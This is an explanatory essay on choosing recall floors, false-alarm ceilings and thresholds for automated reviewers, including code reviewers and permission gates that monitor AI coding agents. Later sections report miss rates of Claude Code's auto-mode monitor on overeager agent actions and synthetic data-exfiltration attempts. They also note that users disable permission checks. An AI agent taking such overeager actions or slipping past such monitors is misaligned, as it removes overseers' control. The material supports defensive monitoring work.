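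Medical reviews usually aim for 95% recall and legal searches for only around 80%, probably because a missing document does more harm in a medical review. One missing trial can change the review's conclusion, while one more email among many similar ones rarely decides a lawsuit. On the bell curves above, with 1% of documents relevant, going from 80% to 95% recall would mean reading about 54 more irrelevant documents for each additional relevant one.

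Even 95% recall may not be enough for the organisations that set the rules. Callaghan, Müller-Hansen, Bond and colleagues (2024) report in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* that guidelines don't yet approve of using machine learning to reduce human screening, because of uncertainty about missed studies. Swab, writing in the *Journal of the Medical Library Association*, reports that as of July 2025 Cochrane, whose reviews are a standard reference in medicine, did not recommend tools that automatically eliminate records. A team working under such a rule can't accept more missed studies in exchange for less screening, so it can only look for the way to comply that takes the least work.

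A floor can also settle a disagreement about how many false alarms are as bad as one missed bug, but teams should first check whether the disagreement affects their choice. Suppose a security team puts the number at 1,000 and the programmers put it at 5. At a base rate of 10%, both groups should choose A over B, because A raises only 2 extra false alarms for each extra bug it catches. They disagree about the choice only when the base rate is low enough that each extra catch brings between 5 and 1,000 extra false alarms, as it does at 1%. Then a negotiated floor may be the best they can do.

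The remaining reason to set a floor is that false alarms do little harm. This is true of automated checks used during training, where a program grades a coding model's output and no person reads the flags. OpenAI advises making such checks catch as many potential mistakes as possible, and Trębacz and colleagues consider over-sensitivity acceptable in them. The checks can also use extra information about the task, which removes the need to guess what a programmer intended. False alarms still do some harm there, because a model trained with an over-sensitive grader may become overly cautious or develop a stilted style.

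### Low precision can be worth paying for

Berry (2026), in *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Imprecision?*, argues that developers of tools for critical tasks are too frightened of low precision. He has in mind tasks such as finding every requirement that a regulation affects, or every ambiguity in a specification. Relevant items are rare, people have no trouble recognising one, and someone must do the whole job by hand if the tool isn't good enough. What matters to the people who check the tool's output is how much they have to read, and precision alone doesn't determine that. Berry uses a measure called selectivity, the share of the input that the tool returns:

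selectivity = base rate × recall ÷ precision

In his main example, 10% of the items are relevant. One tool has 100% recall and 50% precision, and another has 90% recall and 70% precision. The second has the higher F1, .79 compared with .67. The first returns 20% of the input and the second returns 12.9%, so the people checking can find the last tenth of the relevant items by reading another 7.1% of the input. Without a tool, they would have to read all of it. If only 1% of the items were relevant, a tool with perfect recall could have a precision as low as 5% and still return only 20% of the input.

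Checking a flag may also be faster than examining an item from scratch, since the tool can show the relevant passages side by side. Berry defines the vetting speed-up as the time to examine an item unaided divided by the time to check a flag. If it is 3, checking flags on 20% of the input takes about as long as searching 7% of it unaided.

Berry's reasoning also suggests a limit on how much extra review is worth doing to avoid one miss. Finding one relevant item by hand means examining 1 ÷ base rate items on average, which is 10 at a base rate of 10% and 100 at 1%. Berry proposes this number as the weight on recall in an F-beta score. If we use it as the limit instead and compare it with the table above, raising recall from .90 to .95 is worthwhile at both base rates, but raising it from .95 to .99 is not. This limit accounts only for the labour of finding another relevant item, not for any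 harm the missed item does.

Berry himself says the argument doesn't apply when the task is optional, when relevant items are common, or when a moderate recall is enough. Very low precision is another problem. In one of his checks on the formula, a tool for linking requirements to design elements reached 97.1% recall with 1.5% precision on a NASA dataset called CM-1. Its users would still have had to check 42.8% of 51,700 possible links, or about 22,000, to find roughly 350 real ones. It is hard to believe that anyone would stay alert through that many, yet Berry assumes that checking reduces recall only slightly.

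### The case for precision first

Trębacz and colleagues take nearly the opposite position for OpenAI's code reviewer. They "explicitly accepted" somewhat lower recall in return for fewer bad comments, and they worked on recall only after that. Their formula for the value of showing a finding to a programmer is

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

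This is a weighted cost for a single finding, and it doesn't favour precision in itself. The finding is worth showing if its probability of being correct exceeds

(cost of verification + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose verification takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 5. Under OpenAI's formula, a finding that would save 20 minutes needs a 60% chance of being correct to be worth reporting. That threshold falls to 12% for a finding that would save two hours, and to 0.25% for one that would save 100 hours. The formula therefore implies that a reviewer should report a possible catastrophe even on very thin evidence, but not a doubtful typo.

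The argument for precision rests on the claim that people will bypass a system that is slow, noisy or cumbersome. If so, a false alarm wastes programmers' time and also makes them less likely to read the next comment. Trębacz and colleagues don't measure this effect, but they report that programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments within OpenAI, and that over 80% of reactions to comments were positive. For changes written entirely by Codex, 46% of comments led to edits, compared with 53% for changes written by people.

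These figures show that a reviewer tuned for precision is useful, but without a comparison we can't tell whether a noisier one would have done worse. Trust also carries a risk, as Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge. Teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety and check less carefully themselves, which would make every miss more dangerous.

### Twenty years of tolerated false alarms

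Google has used static analysis, which looks for bugs in code without running it, since at least 2006. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) describes three failed attempts to get its engineers to use a bug finder called FindBugs. In one week in 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 FindBugs warnings. They filed bug reports for 1,746 but fixed only 640 of the problems. Many of the warnings were correct but too minor to bother with. By 2014, only 35 Google developers ran FindBugs from the command line, and 20 of them ran it just once.

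Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, in *Tricorder* (2015), describe the platform that succeeded where FindBugs had failed. They define an effective false positive as any report that the user chooses not to act on, even if it is technically correct. The limit depends on where a report appears:

| Where the report appears | Effective false positives that Google tolerates |
|---|---|
| In the compiler, where it stops the build | Essentially none |
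| In code review, as a comment | Under 10% |
| In a code-search tool, for a dedicated clean-up team | More than in code review |

These limits are shares of reports, so they correspond to limits on precision. They are looser where a false alarm is less disruptive. A false report in the compiler stops someone's work, while the clean-up team has set aside time for sorting through reports. Google also had good reason not to insist on recall, because most of its code ran on its own servers, where it could easily release a new version and fix a missed bug soon after somebody noticed it. The 2018 article warns that the trade-offs may be very different for aircraft or medical devices.

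A later Google book chapter on static analysis gives Tricorder an even better overall rate, just below 5%. Programmers clicked "Please fix" about 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times, so "Not useful" made up about 4.8% of the clicks. If that is where the rate comes from, it may be too low, because it leaves out every report that people silently ignored. By Google's formal definition, about 47% of OpenAI's comments would be effective false positives, nearly five times the limit for code review, but the two companies probably aren't counting the same thing.

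Developers may also have become more tolerant of false alarms. O'Callahan (2017), in *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, recalls that when he was a graduate student, everyone assumed developers would reject a noisy tool. He had since noticed communities that accepted high false-positive rates in some domains. The most likely explanation is that some findings are much more valuable than others. Developers will put up with several wrong reports to find a security hole, but not to find an unused variable.

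### What fatigue does to a human check

The best recent evidence on tired reviewers comes from the experiment behind Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default. Testers blocked only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were asked to approve. Their block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

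A system that asks permission for almost everything acts like a reviewer with very high recall and tiny precision, so this tests how well people pick out the rare correct flag. The testers did very badly, and fatigue explains only part of that, because five out of six missed the command even near the start. Anthropic doesn't say in the post whether it assigned the timing at random. If it didn't, some of the decline may come from differences between testers, since people who click quickly get through more prompts. The testers also weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, and Anthropic had a product to promote.

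Data from ordinary use supports the same conclusion. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, most of which are surely harmless. But they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do pay attention when a question is rare and seems to matter. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, which supports OpenAI's claim about bypassing, at least for a system this noisy. The data doesn't establish at what precision, between 1% and 90%, people start to give up.

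Unlike these testers, Berry's experts have time and know the subject, and their only task is to find the relevant items. A team that plans to rely on human checking should find out which group its own people resemble by planting a few known defects among the flags and counting how many the checkers confirm.

### Effective recall

A correct flag is useful only if somebody acts on it, so effective recall is recall multiplied by the share of correct flags that people act on. Suppose programmers act on nine tenths of B's correct flags but only half of A's, because nearly half of A's flags are wrong and the programmers have stopped reading them carefully.

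| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | .90 | .60 |
| Share of correct flags acted on | .50 | .90 |
| Effective recall | .45 | .54 |

Here the reviewer with lower recall gets more bugs fixed, so a recall floor of .80 would leave the team worse off even if it cared only about bugs. A would get more bugs fixed only if programmers acted on at least 60% of its correct flags. The shares in the table are invented. The team has to get the real ones from its own records, because OpenAI and Google report how people responded to one reviewer at one level of noise, not how the response changes as noise increases.

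Even OpenAI's 52.7% doesn't exactly measure the share of correct comments that programmers acted on, because it counts incorrect comments too. If 80% of the comments were correct and programmers acted only on those, they acted on 66% of the correct ones. To measure this share directly, a team has to check a sample of ignored comments to see which were right, which can be slow. Trębacz said in a talk that she had more than once dismissed a comment on her own code, then discovered only after an hour of investigation that it was right.

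Effective recall can also improve without any change in what the reviewer catches. One of Google's checks flagged calls that passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. Its developers got about one complaint a week that the check was wrong, but it was right every time. Users didn't know that the function accepted only one kind of placeholder. The complaints stopped when the team added that fact to the check's message.

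If a reviewer blocks actions automatically, nobody can ignore its flags, so the share of flags acted on is 1. People can still turn the reviewer off, so its effective recall is its recall multiplied by the share of dangerous actions it reviews.

### Is every floor arbitrary?

A recall floor of .90 is a round number, and a version with a recall of .899 is no worse than one with .901. Google's 10% limit has the same weakness. According to a footnote in the 2018 article, one author chose it "somewhat arbitrarily", although it later seemed to suit developers and matched the limits at other companies. Counting each miss as a fixed number of false alarms isn't obviously better grounded, since few teams could defend 10 false alarms per miss against 5 or 20.

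A reviewer's measured recall is a better basis for a floor than a round number such as .80 or .90. Berry recommends measuring "humanly achievable recall", the share of relevant items that an average expert finds working alone, which is 85% in his example. A tool well below that level would be worse than the person it is meant to help, which is a reason to set the floor there. A team replacing an existing reviewer can use that reviewer's recall, if it was satisfactory. Either way, the team should calculate the trade-off between recall and false alarms that the floor implies and ask whether anyone would knowingly accept it.

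It also helps to check whether the winning version changes with the floor. If the same version wins at .85, .90 and .95, the team has no need to argue about the exact number. If the winner changes, the decision depends on how many more false alarms the team would accept for higher recall, and the team should make that judgment openly.

The more serious objection is that a recall floor counts all misses alike. Norman, Leeflang and colleagues (2019) call recall a crude measure for systematic reviews, because a review with high recall can still lack the evidence it needs. They propose to stop screening when the combined result of the studies is stable. A code reviewer could similarly have a separate floor for severe defects, with misses weighed against false alarms for the rest. A floor of .95 on bugs that expose customers' data is much easier to defend than a floor of .90 on everything, even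 though it requires its own set of test cases.

### Choosing a rule

The considerations above boil down to a short procedure.

1. Find out what happens to a miss. If later checks catch most misses and repairs are cheap, use a weighted cost or a false-alarm ceiling.
2. Find out who handles a false alarm. If people are free to ignore flags, compare versions by effective recall.
3. Write down the lowest and highest price per miss that anyone on the team would defend. If both prices select the same version, use it and stop.
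4. Otherwise, or if some misses are irreversible, set a floor for the defects that matter most. Calculate its implied price at the expected base rate, and change the floor if nobody would pay that price.
5. If the people or systems downstream can handle only a limited number of flags, add a ceiling. If no version satisfies both limits, improve the reviewer or add capacity, and don't quietly lower the floor.

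Suppose a team uses an automated code reviewer for advice and makes 50 changes a day, 5 of them defective. Tests and human colleagues also check every change. Reviewer A would catch 4.5 of the defects and raise 4 false alarms a day, while B would catch 3 and raise 1. If programmers act on the shares of correct flags assumed above, they would fix 2.25 defects a day using A and 2.7 using B. The team should start with B and a ceiling of, say, two false comments a day, then measure how many correct comments people act on. If it later finds that they would act on 70% of A's correct flags, A's effective recall becomes .63 and the team should switch to A. The team can set a recall floor for severe defects in payment code, since OpenAI's reviewer, for example, accepts different instructions for different parts of a codebase.

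A gate on irreversible actions needs a ceiling on its false-alarm rate as well as a recall floor. With only its first stage, Claude Code's auto mode blocks 8.5% of harmless actions, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. At that rate, harmless actions alone would produce twenty blocks after about 235 actions, and the session would then depend on a human who may be approving everything. With both stages, the rate is 0.4%, and twenty false blocks would take about 5,000 actions. Beyond some point, making the gate stricter sends more decisions to a weaker check. The floor should cover only actions that do serious harm, such as those at level 7 and above on the scale Anthropic uses to grade incidents, where 0 is overwriting a scratch file and 7 is deleting rows from a production database. For a few kinds of action, such as sending secrets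 outside the company, a flat prohibition is simpler than a floor. Anthropic has a list of these that auto mode is designed never to approve.

A recall floor is nearly always right for a first-stage filter, because a second stage will examine everything the filter flags and nobody will look at what it drops. Suppose a team wants to find 90% of the relevant documents in a collection where 1% are relevant, and its human readers recognise 95% of the relevant documents they see. The filter then needs a recall of about .95. On the bell curves fitted to A and B, a filter with that recall would pass on 14% of the collection, and about one in 15 of those documents would be relevant. If the readers have time for 20% of the collection, they can read everything the filter passes on, so the low precision doesn't matter. A filter with a recall of .99 would pass on 26%, which is more than they could read.

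## Reducing false alarms without falling below the floor

Once a team has set a recall floor, it can work on false alarms. With c as the floor, the problem is

maximise precision, subject to recall ≥ c

If recall is well above the floor c, the team can have the reviewer flag less, giving up some recall for fewer false alarms. The methods below differ in how much work they take and in how sure the team can be that recall hasn't fallen below c.

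### Why the floor binds

Mackey, Luo and Eban (2018) show in *Constrained Classification and Ranking via Quantiles* that maximising precision with a recall floor normally amounts to minimising false alarms. The easiest way to get high precision is to flag only the few most suspicious items, so without a floor the best solution would have very low recall. With a floor, recall normally ends up as low as the floor permits, and the floor is then said to bind. Suppose the test set has 61 defects and the floor is .90. Catching 54 gives a recall of .885, which is too low, so the solution catches 55, a recall of .902. Precision is then 55 ÷ (55 + false alarms), which can only be raised by reducing false alarms.

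This also sets the threshold at the score of the 55th most suspicious defect, or in general at the highest score that still flags a share c of the defects.

The argument has an exception. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 of 100 defects with 40 false alarms, and a slightly lower threshold adds 10 catches and 1 false alarm. Precision rises from .667 to .687, so with a recall floor of .80, the lower threshold gives the highest precision and the higher one gives the fewest false alarms. This can't happen if items with higher scores are always more likely to be defective, but it can in small samples or when a group of similar defects all score just below the threshold. The items just below a threshold are worth checking before it is set, because catching a few more defects may add almost no false alarms.

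A harder problem is that the floor applies to true recall, while the team only sees recall on a sample. Scott, Bellala and Willett (2009), in *The False Discovery Rate for Statistical Pattern Recognition*, worked out what a team can promise when it picks from a fixed list of M reviewers using n independent defects. Their rule uses a margin for sampling error:

margin = √((ln M + ln(2/δ)) ÷ 2n)

The rule accepts any reviewer whose observed recall is at most one margin below the floor. Among those, it picks the one with the highest precision after subtracting a similar margin for precision, which depends on the number of flags. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the chosen reviewer's true recall is at most two margins below the floor, and its precision is within two precision margins of that of the most precise reviewer on the list that meets the floor.

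This guarantee is weak in practice. With 20 reviewers, 100 defects and δ = .05, the margin is .18, so a floor of .90 guarantees a recall of only .53. With 1,000 defects it guarantees .78. To guarantee the floor itself, a team can require an observed recall one margin above the floor instead of one margin below it. With 1,000 defects, the required recall is .958. With 100, it would exceed 1, so no reviewer could qualify. Choosing among thresholds of a single reviewer needs far fewer cases.

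### Setting a threshold on held-out scores

If the reviewer gives each item a suspicion score, the easiest way to reduce false alarms is to try several thresholds on cases not used to build or tune the reviewer. In this invented example, the floor is .90 and the test set has 61 defects and 600 clean items. The lower bound is the exact one at 95% confidence, calculated as in the section on test size.

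| Threshold | Catches | Observed recall | Lower bound on recall | False alarms | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .20 | 61 | 1.000 | .952 | 150 | 25.0% |
| .30 | 60 | .984 | .925 | 96 | 16.0% |
| .40 | 59 | .967 | .900 | 60 | 10.0% |
| .50 | 57 | .934 | .856 | 36 | 6.0% |
| .60 | 55 | .902 | .815 | 21 | 3.5% |

The team should use a threshold of .40, the highest with a lower bound on recall of at least .90, and accept 60 false alarms. A threshold of .60 has only 21 false alarms and an observed recall just above the floor, but its true recall could easily be .85 or lower.

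The 39 extra false alarms are mostly due to the small size of the test set. With 179 defects, the team could allow up to 11 misses, an observed recall of .939. A threshold a little below .50 might then pass, which would reduce false alarms by about a third.

Trying five thresholds on the same defects doesn't weaken the 95% confidence, because a higher threshold never catches a defect that a lower one misses. The team can choose too high a threshold only if the lowest threshold whose true recall is below the floor passes the test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The same isn't true of trying five prompts, because any of them could pass by luck.

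### Thresholds with a guarantee

The umbrella algorithm of Tong, Feng and Li turns the same calculation into a procedure that works with any scoring method. For a recall floor, it goes like this:

1. Build the scoring method without using the n defects set aside for the threshold.
2. Score those n defects and sort them from least to most suspicious.
3. For each position k in the list, calculate the chance that a reviewer with a true recall of exactly c would miss at most k − 1 of n defects.
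4. Take the largest k for which this chance is at most 5%, and flag every item that scores at least as high as the defect in that position.

With 61 defects and a floor of .90, a threshold at the third-lowest score has a 4.9% chance of giving a true recall below the floor, and one at the fourth-lowest has a chance of more than 5%. The threshold therefore goes at the third-lowest score, which leaves two misses, as in the table. This guarantees that true recall will be below the floor in at most 5% of the test sets a team might have drawn, assuming that the test defects and future ones are independent draws from the same source. With fewer than 29 defects, no position meets the 5% limit for this floor.

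Conformal risk control makes a weaker promise and allows more misses. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to monitors that watch a language model's output as it appears. For misses, the rule is to choose the least sensitive threshold for which

(misses + 1) ÷ (defects + 1) ≤ 1 − c

With 61 defects and a floor of .90, this allows five misses. Recall is then guaranteed to be at least .90 on average over all the test sets that could have been drawn. The guarantee requires the test defects and future ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, which is a slightly weaker condition than independence.

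| Rule | Misses allowed on 61 defects | Threshold chosen from the table | False alarms | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed recall at least .90 | 6 | .60 | 21 | Nothing |
| Conformal risk control | 5 | .50 | 36 | Recall of at least .90 on average |
| Umbrella algorithm | 2 | .40 | 60 | At most a 5% chance that recall is below .90 |

Conformal risk control guarantees recall only on average, so a team that sets its threshold as high as the method allows here will have a true recall below .90 about 42% of the time. That may be fine for a company that calibrates hundreds of reviewers and cares about the total number of misses. A team with one reviewer in front of a production database should use the stricter rule. Schirmer and colleagues also give a high-probability version of their method, which they recommend when a single violation is serious and enough calibration cases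 are available.

They tested both versions on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, with a second model scoring each step. The miss rate stayed within the chosen limit, but a strict limit produced many false alarms. The false-alarm rate was higher for solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, than for those by Mistral 7B, which solved 26%. This rate is a share of correct solutions only, so the mix of right and wrong answers can't explain the difference. The likely reason is that a strong model's mistakes look more like its correct work.

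No threshold rule can make up for a poor score. In another test, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the second model's score with the probabilities Mistral had given to the words it wrote, which require no extra computation. At a false-alarm limit of around 30%, the monitor caught about half of the wrong solutions using these probabilities, compared with more than 90% using the second model's score.

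### Training with the floor built in

Most teams train a classifier for general accuracy and adjust the threshold afterwards. This would be ideal if the classifier's probabilities were exactly right, but in practice some are wrong, and training for accuracy doesn't steer those errors away from the region where the threshold will end up. *Scalable Learning of Non-Decomposable Objectives* (Eban, Schain and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a small set of points. The straight line that best separates them is 90% accurate, and moving it until recall is 95% lowers precision to 50%. A different line has the same recall and a precision of about 65%, which reduces false alarms from 95 to about 51 for every 95 catches.

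To find the better line, training has to take the floor into account. But computers usually train models by making many small adjustments that reduce an error, and a count of misses doesn't change smoothly. A tiny adjustment usually leaves the count as it was, so it gives no hint of which way to go. Eban and colleagues therefore replace the counts with smooth substitutes. If m is an item's score minus the threshold, its loss is

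max(0, 1 − m) for a defective item

max(0, 1 + m) for a clean item

The total loss on clean items is never less than the number of false alarms. One minus the average loss on defective items, called smooth recall below, is never more than the true recall. Training then looks for a model that minimises L while a number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is set to maximise it:

L = total loss on clean items + λ × (c − smooth recall)

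Each training step makes two updates, where γ is a small step size:

model parameters ← model parameters − γ × gradient of L

λ ← max(0, λ + γ × (c − smooth recall))

Eban and colleagues write out the updates for the reverse problem, maximizing recall at a given precision, but the updates have the same form here. While smooth recall is below the floor, λ rises and missed defects count for more. Once it is above the floor, λ falls and training concentrates on false alarms. Dividing λ by the number of defects gives the number of false alarms that count as much as one miss. The previous section worked out the ratio that a floor implies after the fact, while this method finds one during training.

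The substitute for recall underestimates it. Suppose four defects score 2, 1, .5 and −.5 relative to the threshold. The reviewer catches three of them, for a recall of .75, but their losses are 0, 0, .5 and 1.5, which give a smooth recall of only .50. A model trained this way may end up well above the floor, with more false alarms than necessary. *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints* (Goh, Cotter and colleagues, 2016) uses a closer substitute called a ramp. It counts a defect as 0 if it scores at least half a point below the threshold, 1 if at least half a point above, and a fraction in between. For these four defects, the ramp gives exactly .75. However, the training problem is no longer convex, so the result depends on where training starts.

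Neural networks have this difficulty anyway. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, point out that the two updates may then swing between solutions and never settle. They use the smooth substitutes only in the model's update, which needs a gradient, and adjust λ by the real counts. Their guarantee applies to a random mixture of models, with at most one more model than there are constraints. With a single recall floor, the mixture has up to two models, and one is picked at random for each item. This would be awkward for a code reviewer, because resubmitting the same change could produce a different verdict. Their method can also produce a single fixed model, but without the guarantee.

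Mackey and colleagues don't use λ. At every step, they recalculate the threshold from the defects' current scores. This keeps recall on the training data at the floor, so training only has to reduce the loss on clean items. One of their objections to the λ method is that it guarantees the floor only if training runs to the very end, and people who train neural networks routinely stop early. In their own method, the threshold depends on the score of a single defect, so a small change in the model can shift it abruptly. To steady it, they average over defects with similar scores.

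All of these methods enforce the floor on the training data, so the team still has to set the final threshold on held-out cases. They also require access to the model's parameters, which a team that rents a language model usually doesn't have. That team could still train a small classifier on the reviewer's outputs, such as the stated severity, the type of problem and the size of the change.

### Reviewers that give only verdicts

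A language model that answers "problem" or "no problem" has no threshold to adjust, but a team can build a score from several verdicts, for example by running the reviewer several times on each item and counting the flags. Suppose the runs are independent, and the reviewer flags a certain defect in 60% of runs and a certain clean item in 10%.

| Rule | Chance of flagging the defect | Chance of flagging the clean item |
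|---|---|---|
| Single run | .60 | .10 |
| At least 1 of 5 runs | .99 | .41 |
| At least 2 of 5 runs | .91 | .08 |
| At least 3 of 5 runs | .68 | .01 |

Running a reviewer five times and requiring at least two flags produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single run, at five times the cost. But this helps only if verdicts vary from run to run. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 reviews by Claude Opus 5.5, no verdict changed, so five votes from a reviewer like that would be nearly the same as one.

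Graded strictness works even if the verdicts are stable. The team writes stricter and looser versions of the instructions, as OpenAI did for its code reviewer, and scores each item by the strictest version that still flags it. Asking the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 takes less compute, though the ratings may cluster at one end of the scale. Both approaches produce scores that the threshold methods above can use.

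An early system with an adjustable setting of this kind was CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to write critiques of code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, had it generate 28 samples for each piece of code and keep the critique with the highest value of

quality score + length modifier × number of passages criticised

A separate model, trained on human ratings, supplied the quality score. Raising the length modifier favoured critiques that raised more points, which were more comprehensive but also had more invented bugs and nitpicks. OpenAI could therefore adjust this trade-off without retraining the model, and McAleese and colleagues plotted the curve for four values of the modifier. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques achieved a better trade-off than any point on the curve, partly by deleting bad comments. The curve can't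 be used to set a recall floor, because its axes measure human preferences between critiques instead of rates. McAleese and colleagues also say they don't know which balance is best for their purpose of helping people rate ChatGPT's answers.

### A search loop with a gate

Teams usually improve a language-model reviewer by editing its prompt, giving it more context or adding a checking step. Each edit produces a new version, and the team has to decide whether to keep it. With a recall floor, the decision can follow a fixed procedure:

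```
best = current version
repeat until the budget runs out:
    candidate = edit best, using its errors on the TUNING cases
    run candidate on the GATE cases

    if best does not pass the floor:
        # raise recall first
        if candidate has higher recall than best:
            best = candidate
    else if candidate does not pass the floor:
        reject candidate
    else if candidate has fewer false alarms than best:
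        best = candidate
    else:
        reject candidate

run best once on the FINAL cases
release it only if it passes the floor there

"passes the floor" = the lower confidence bound on recall is at least c
```

Suppose the recall floor is .90 and the gate cases are 179 defects and 1,000 clean changes, so a version passes if it misses at most 11 of the defects. A search might go as follows.

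| Version | Edit | Misses | False alarms | Decision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting prompt | 25 | 60 | Fails the floor | .78 |
| 1 | "Report anything suspicious" | 9 | 150 | Keep: higher recall | .68 |
| 2 | Also reads the code that calls the changed function | 10 | 95 | Keep: passes, fewer false alarms | .76 |
| 3 | Reports only bugs for which it can give a failing input | 19 | 30 | Reject: fails the floor | .87 |
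| 4 | Drops a finding only if a test disproves it | 11 | 70 | Keep: passes, fewer false alarms | .81 |

A search by F1 would have rejected version 1 immediately and selected version 3 as the best of all five, though it misses 19 defects. The loop ends with version 4, which has 10 more false alarms and 14 fewer misses than the starting prompt.

If no version meets the recall floor, the loop uses only recall to compare versions, and the false-alarm rate can get very high. This is deliberate, because it is usually easier to remove false alarms from a reviewer that catches the defects than to improve recall in one that misses them. But the easiest way to meet the floor is to flag everything, so a team with a false-alarm ceiling should check that the search brings the rate back under it.

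The three sets of cases have to be separate. People or models study the tuning cases in detail, so those cases stop being a fair test almost at once. The gate cases stay fair for longer because whoever edits the prompt sees only the verdict on each version, but they also become less fair with repeated use. Goh and colleagues explain that every decision to replace one model with another based on the same test set ties the surviving model more closely to that set. The problem is worse when the versions differ on only a few borderline items, as successive prompts often do. If 20 versions all have a true recall just below .90 and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes the gate. In practice, the versions will tend to miss the same defects, which lowers the chance, but it will still be well above the 5% chance for a single version.

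The final cases protect against this as long as the team uses them only once. If the chosen version fails there, the team needs new final cases before it tries again. Goh and colleagues recommend drawing a fresh sample for every comparison and labelling only the items on which the two versions disagree. In their example, the old model is 70% accurate and the new one 75%. If the new model only corrects mistakes, the two disagree on 5% of items, and about a dozen labels are enough to establish that the new one is better. If it also makes many new mistakes, they disagree on 55% of items, and establishing this takes nearly 1,000 labels. So small edits need fewer labels to verify and are also easier to understand. To measure recall, however, each fresh sample must contain new defects, and few teams have a steady supply of them.

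### Gate or penalty

The alternative to a gate is to have the search maximise a score that penalises misses more than false alarms. Susnjak (2026), in *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows*, does this for a screener of scientific abstracts. An optimiser called GEPA has a larger language model read the screener's mistakes and rewrite its instructions, leaving the rules for which studies are relevant unchanged. Each correct decision scores 1, keeping an irrelevant study scores 0.4, and discarding a relevant one scores 0.

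A false alarm therefore loses .6 and a miss loses 1, so one miss counts as much as 1.67 false alarms. Susnjak calls the .4 a policy choice and suggests also trying .2 and .6, which would make a miss count as much as 1.25 or 2.5 false alarms. All of these ratios are low for a task in which misses are supposed to be the worse error. They are easier to defend on his test data, because his reported results imply that about 62% of the abstracts were relevant. At that base rate, Berry's limit on the work justified to find one more relevant item is 1.6 false alarms. In a collection where 1% are relevant, the limit would be 100, and someone who copied the .4 would get a screener that discards far too much.

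The penalty also did not hold recall at any set level. The starting prompt had a recall of .896, averaged over five runs with a small open model. After the shortest search, average recall was .938, the highest of any setting, but the screener also kept more studies overall. Longer searches with the same penalty ended at different trade-offs between recall and false alarms. The second-longest had the best F1, and the longest did worse on both F1 and the penalty score. None of these searches averaged 95% recall, and the scoring would not have flagged the shortfall for a reviewer who needed that level.

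Cotter and colleagues prefer constraints to penalties for a related reason. A requirement of 80% recall in India means the same thing whether it is the classifier's only requirement or one of a hundred, while the right weight for one penalty depends on all the others. The same problem would arise if a code reviewer used penalties to enforce separate recall floors for security bugs, data loss and crashes.

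Penalties do avoid the sharp cut-off at the floor discussed in the previous section. In the search above, version 4 would score best under a penalty if a miss counted as much as 5 to 25 false alarms, so a team that weights misses in that range would reach the same decision without a gate. With Susnjak's weight of 1.67, version 3 would score best. The range also depends on the share of incoming changes that are defective. If only 1% were, it would run from about 90 to 440.

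A penalty and a gate can work together. The penalty is useful on the tuning cases because it gives an optimiser a direction for improvement, and GEPA can also use a written explanation of each error. The gate is then used to choose which of the proposed versions to keep. Susnjak already separates training, validation and test cases, so adding a floor to his protocol would take only one more check.

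### Two-stage review

A common way to cut false alarms is to add a second stage, as in Claude Code's auto mode, but this also increases misses. Besides the 52 real overeager actions described earlier, Anthropic's March 2026 test included 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company. On these, the second stage raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%.

Both stages use the same model and the same prompt, except for the last instruction, so they are in effect one reviewer at two levels of strictness. This also saves money, because the slow reasoning runs only on the few actions the first stage flags, and the system can reuse most of its work on the shared prompt.

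A defect has to get through both stages to count as a catch, so their recalls multiply:

recall of the pipeline = recall of stage 1 × share of stage 1's catches that stage 2 keeps

False-alarm rates multiply across the stages in the same way. Dividing Anthropic's rates for the two stages combined by its rates for the first stage alone gives the share of flags that the second stage kept.

| | Harmless actions | Real overeager actions | Synthetic data theft |
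|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by stage 1 | 8.5% | 93.4% | 98.2% |
| Share of those that stage 2 kept | about 5% | 89% | 96% |
| Flagged by both | 0.4% | 83% | 94.3% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms and 11% of the correct flags on overeager actions. That is good filtering by most standards, but it removed too many correct flags to meet a recall floor of .90. The first stage's recall was .934, so the second stage could remove at most 3.6% of the correct flags (1 − .90 ÷ .934).

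A team that applies the floor to each stage separately will therefore end up below it. Two stages with a recall of .90 each have a combined recall of .81 if their misses are unrelated. The combined figure could range from .80, if they never miss the same defect, to .90, if they miss exactly the same ones. To reach .90 with unrelated misses, two equal stages would each need about .95, and three would each need about .965. Because the team can't know in advance how much the misses overlap, it should measure recall on the whole pipeline.

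Recall for the whole pipeline also depends on which items get reviewed. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit files inside the project without any check, on the grounds that reading changes nothing and the user can undo edits through version control. If 5% of overeager actions were of these kinds, the two stages would never see them, and overall recall on overeager actions would fall from .83 to .95 × .83, or .79.

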